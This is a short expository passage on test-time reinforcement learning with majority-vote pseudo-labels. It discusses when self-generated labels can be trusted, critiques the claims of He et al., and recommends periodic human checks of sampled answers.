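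Without such a check, it is hard to know when to stop training. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no formal framework for deciding when self-generated labels are reliable. He et al. propose using the training step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training on correct answers. They say this needs no correct answers, but they define collapse by comparing the vote with the true reward. A developer should have people check a sample of answers before training and again at intervals, because the model's own reward can keep rising after its accuracy has begun to fall.
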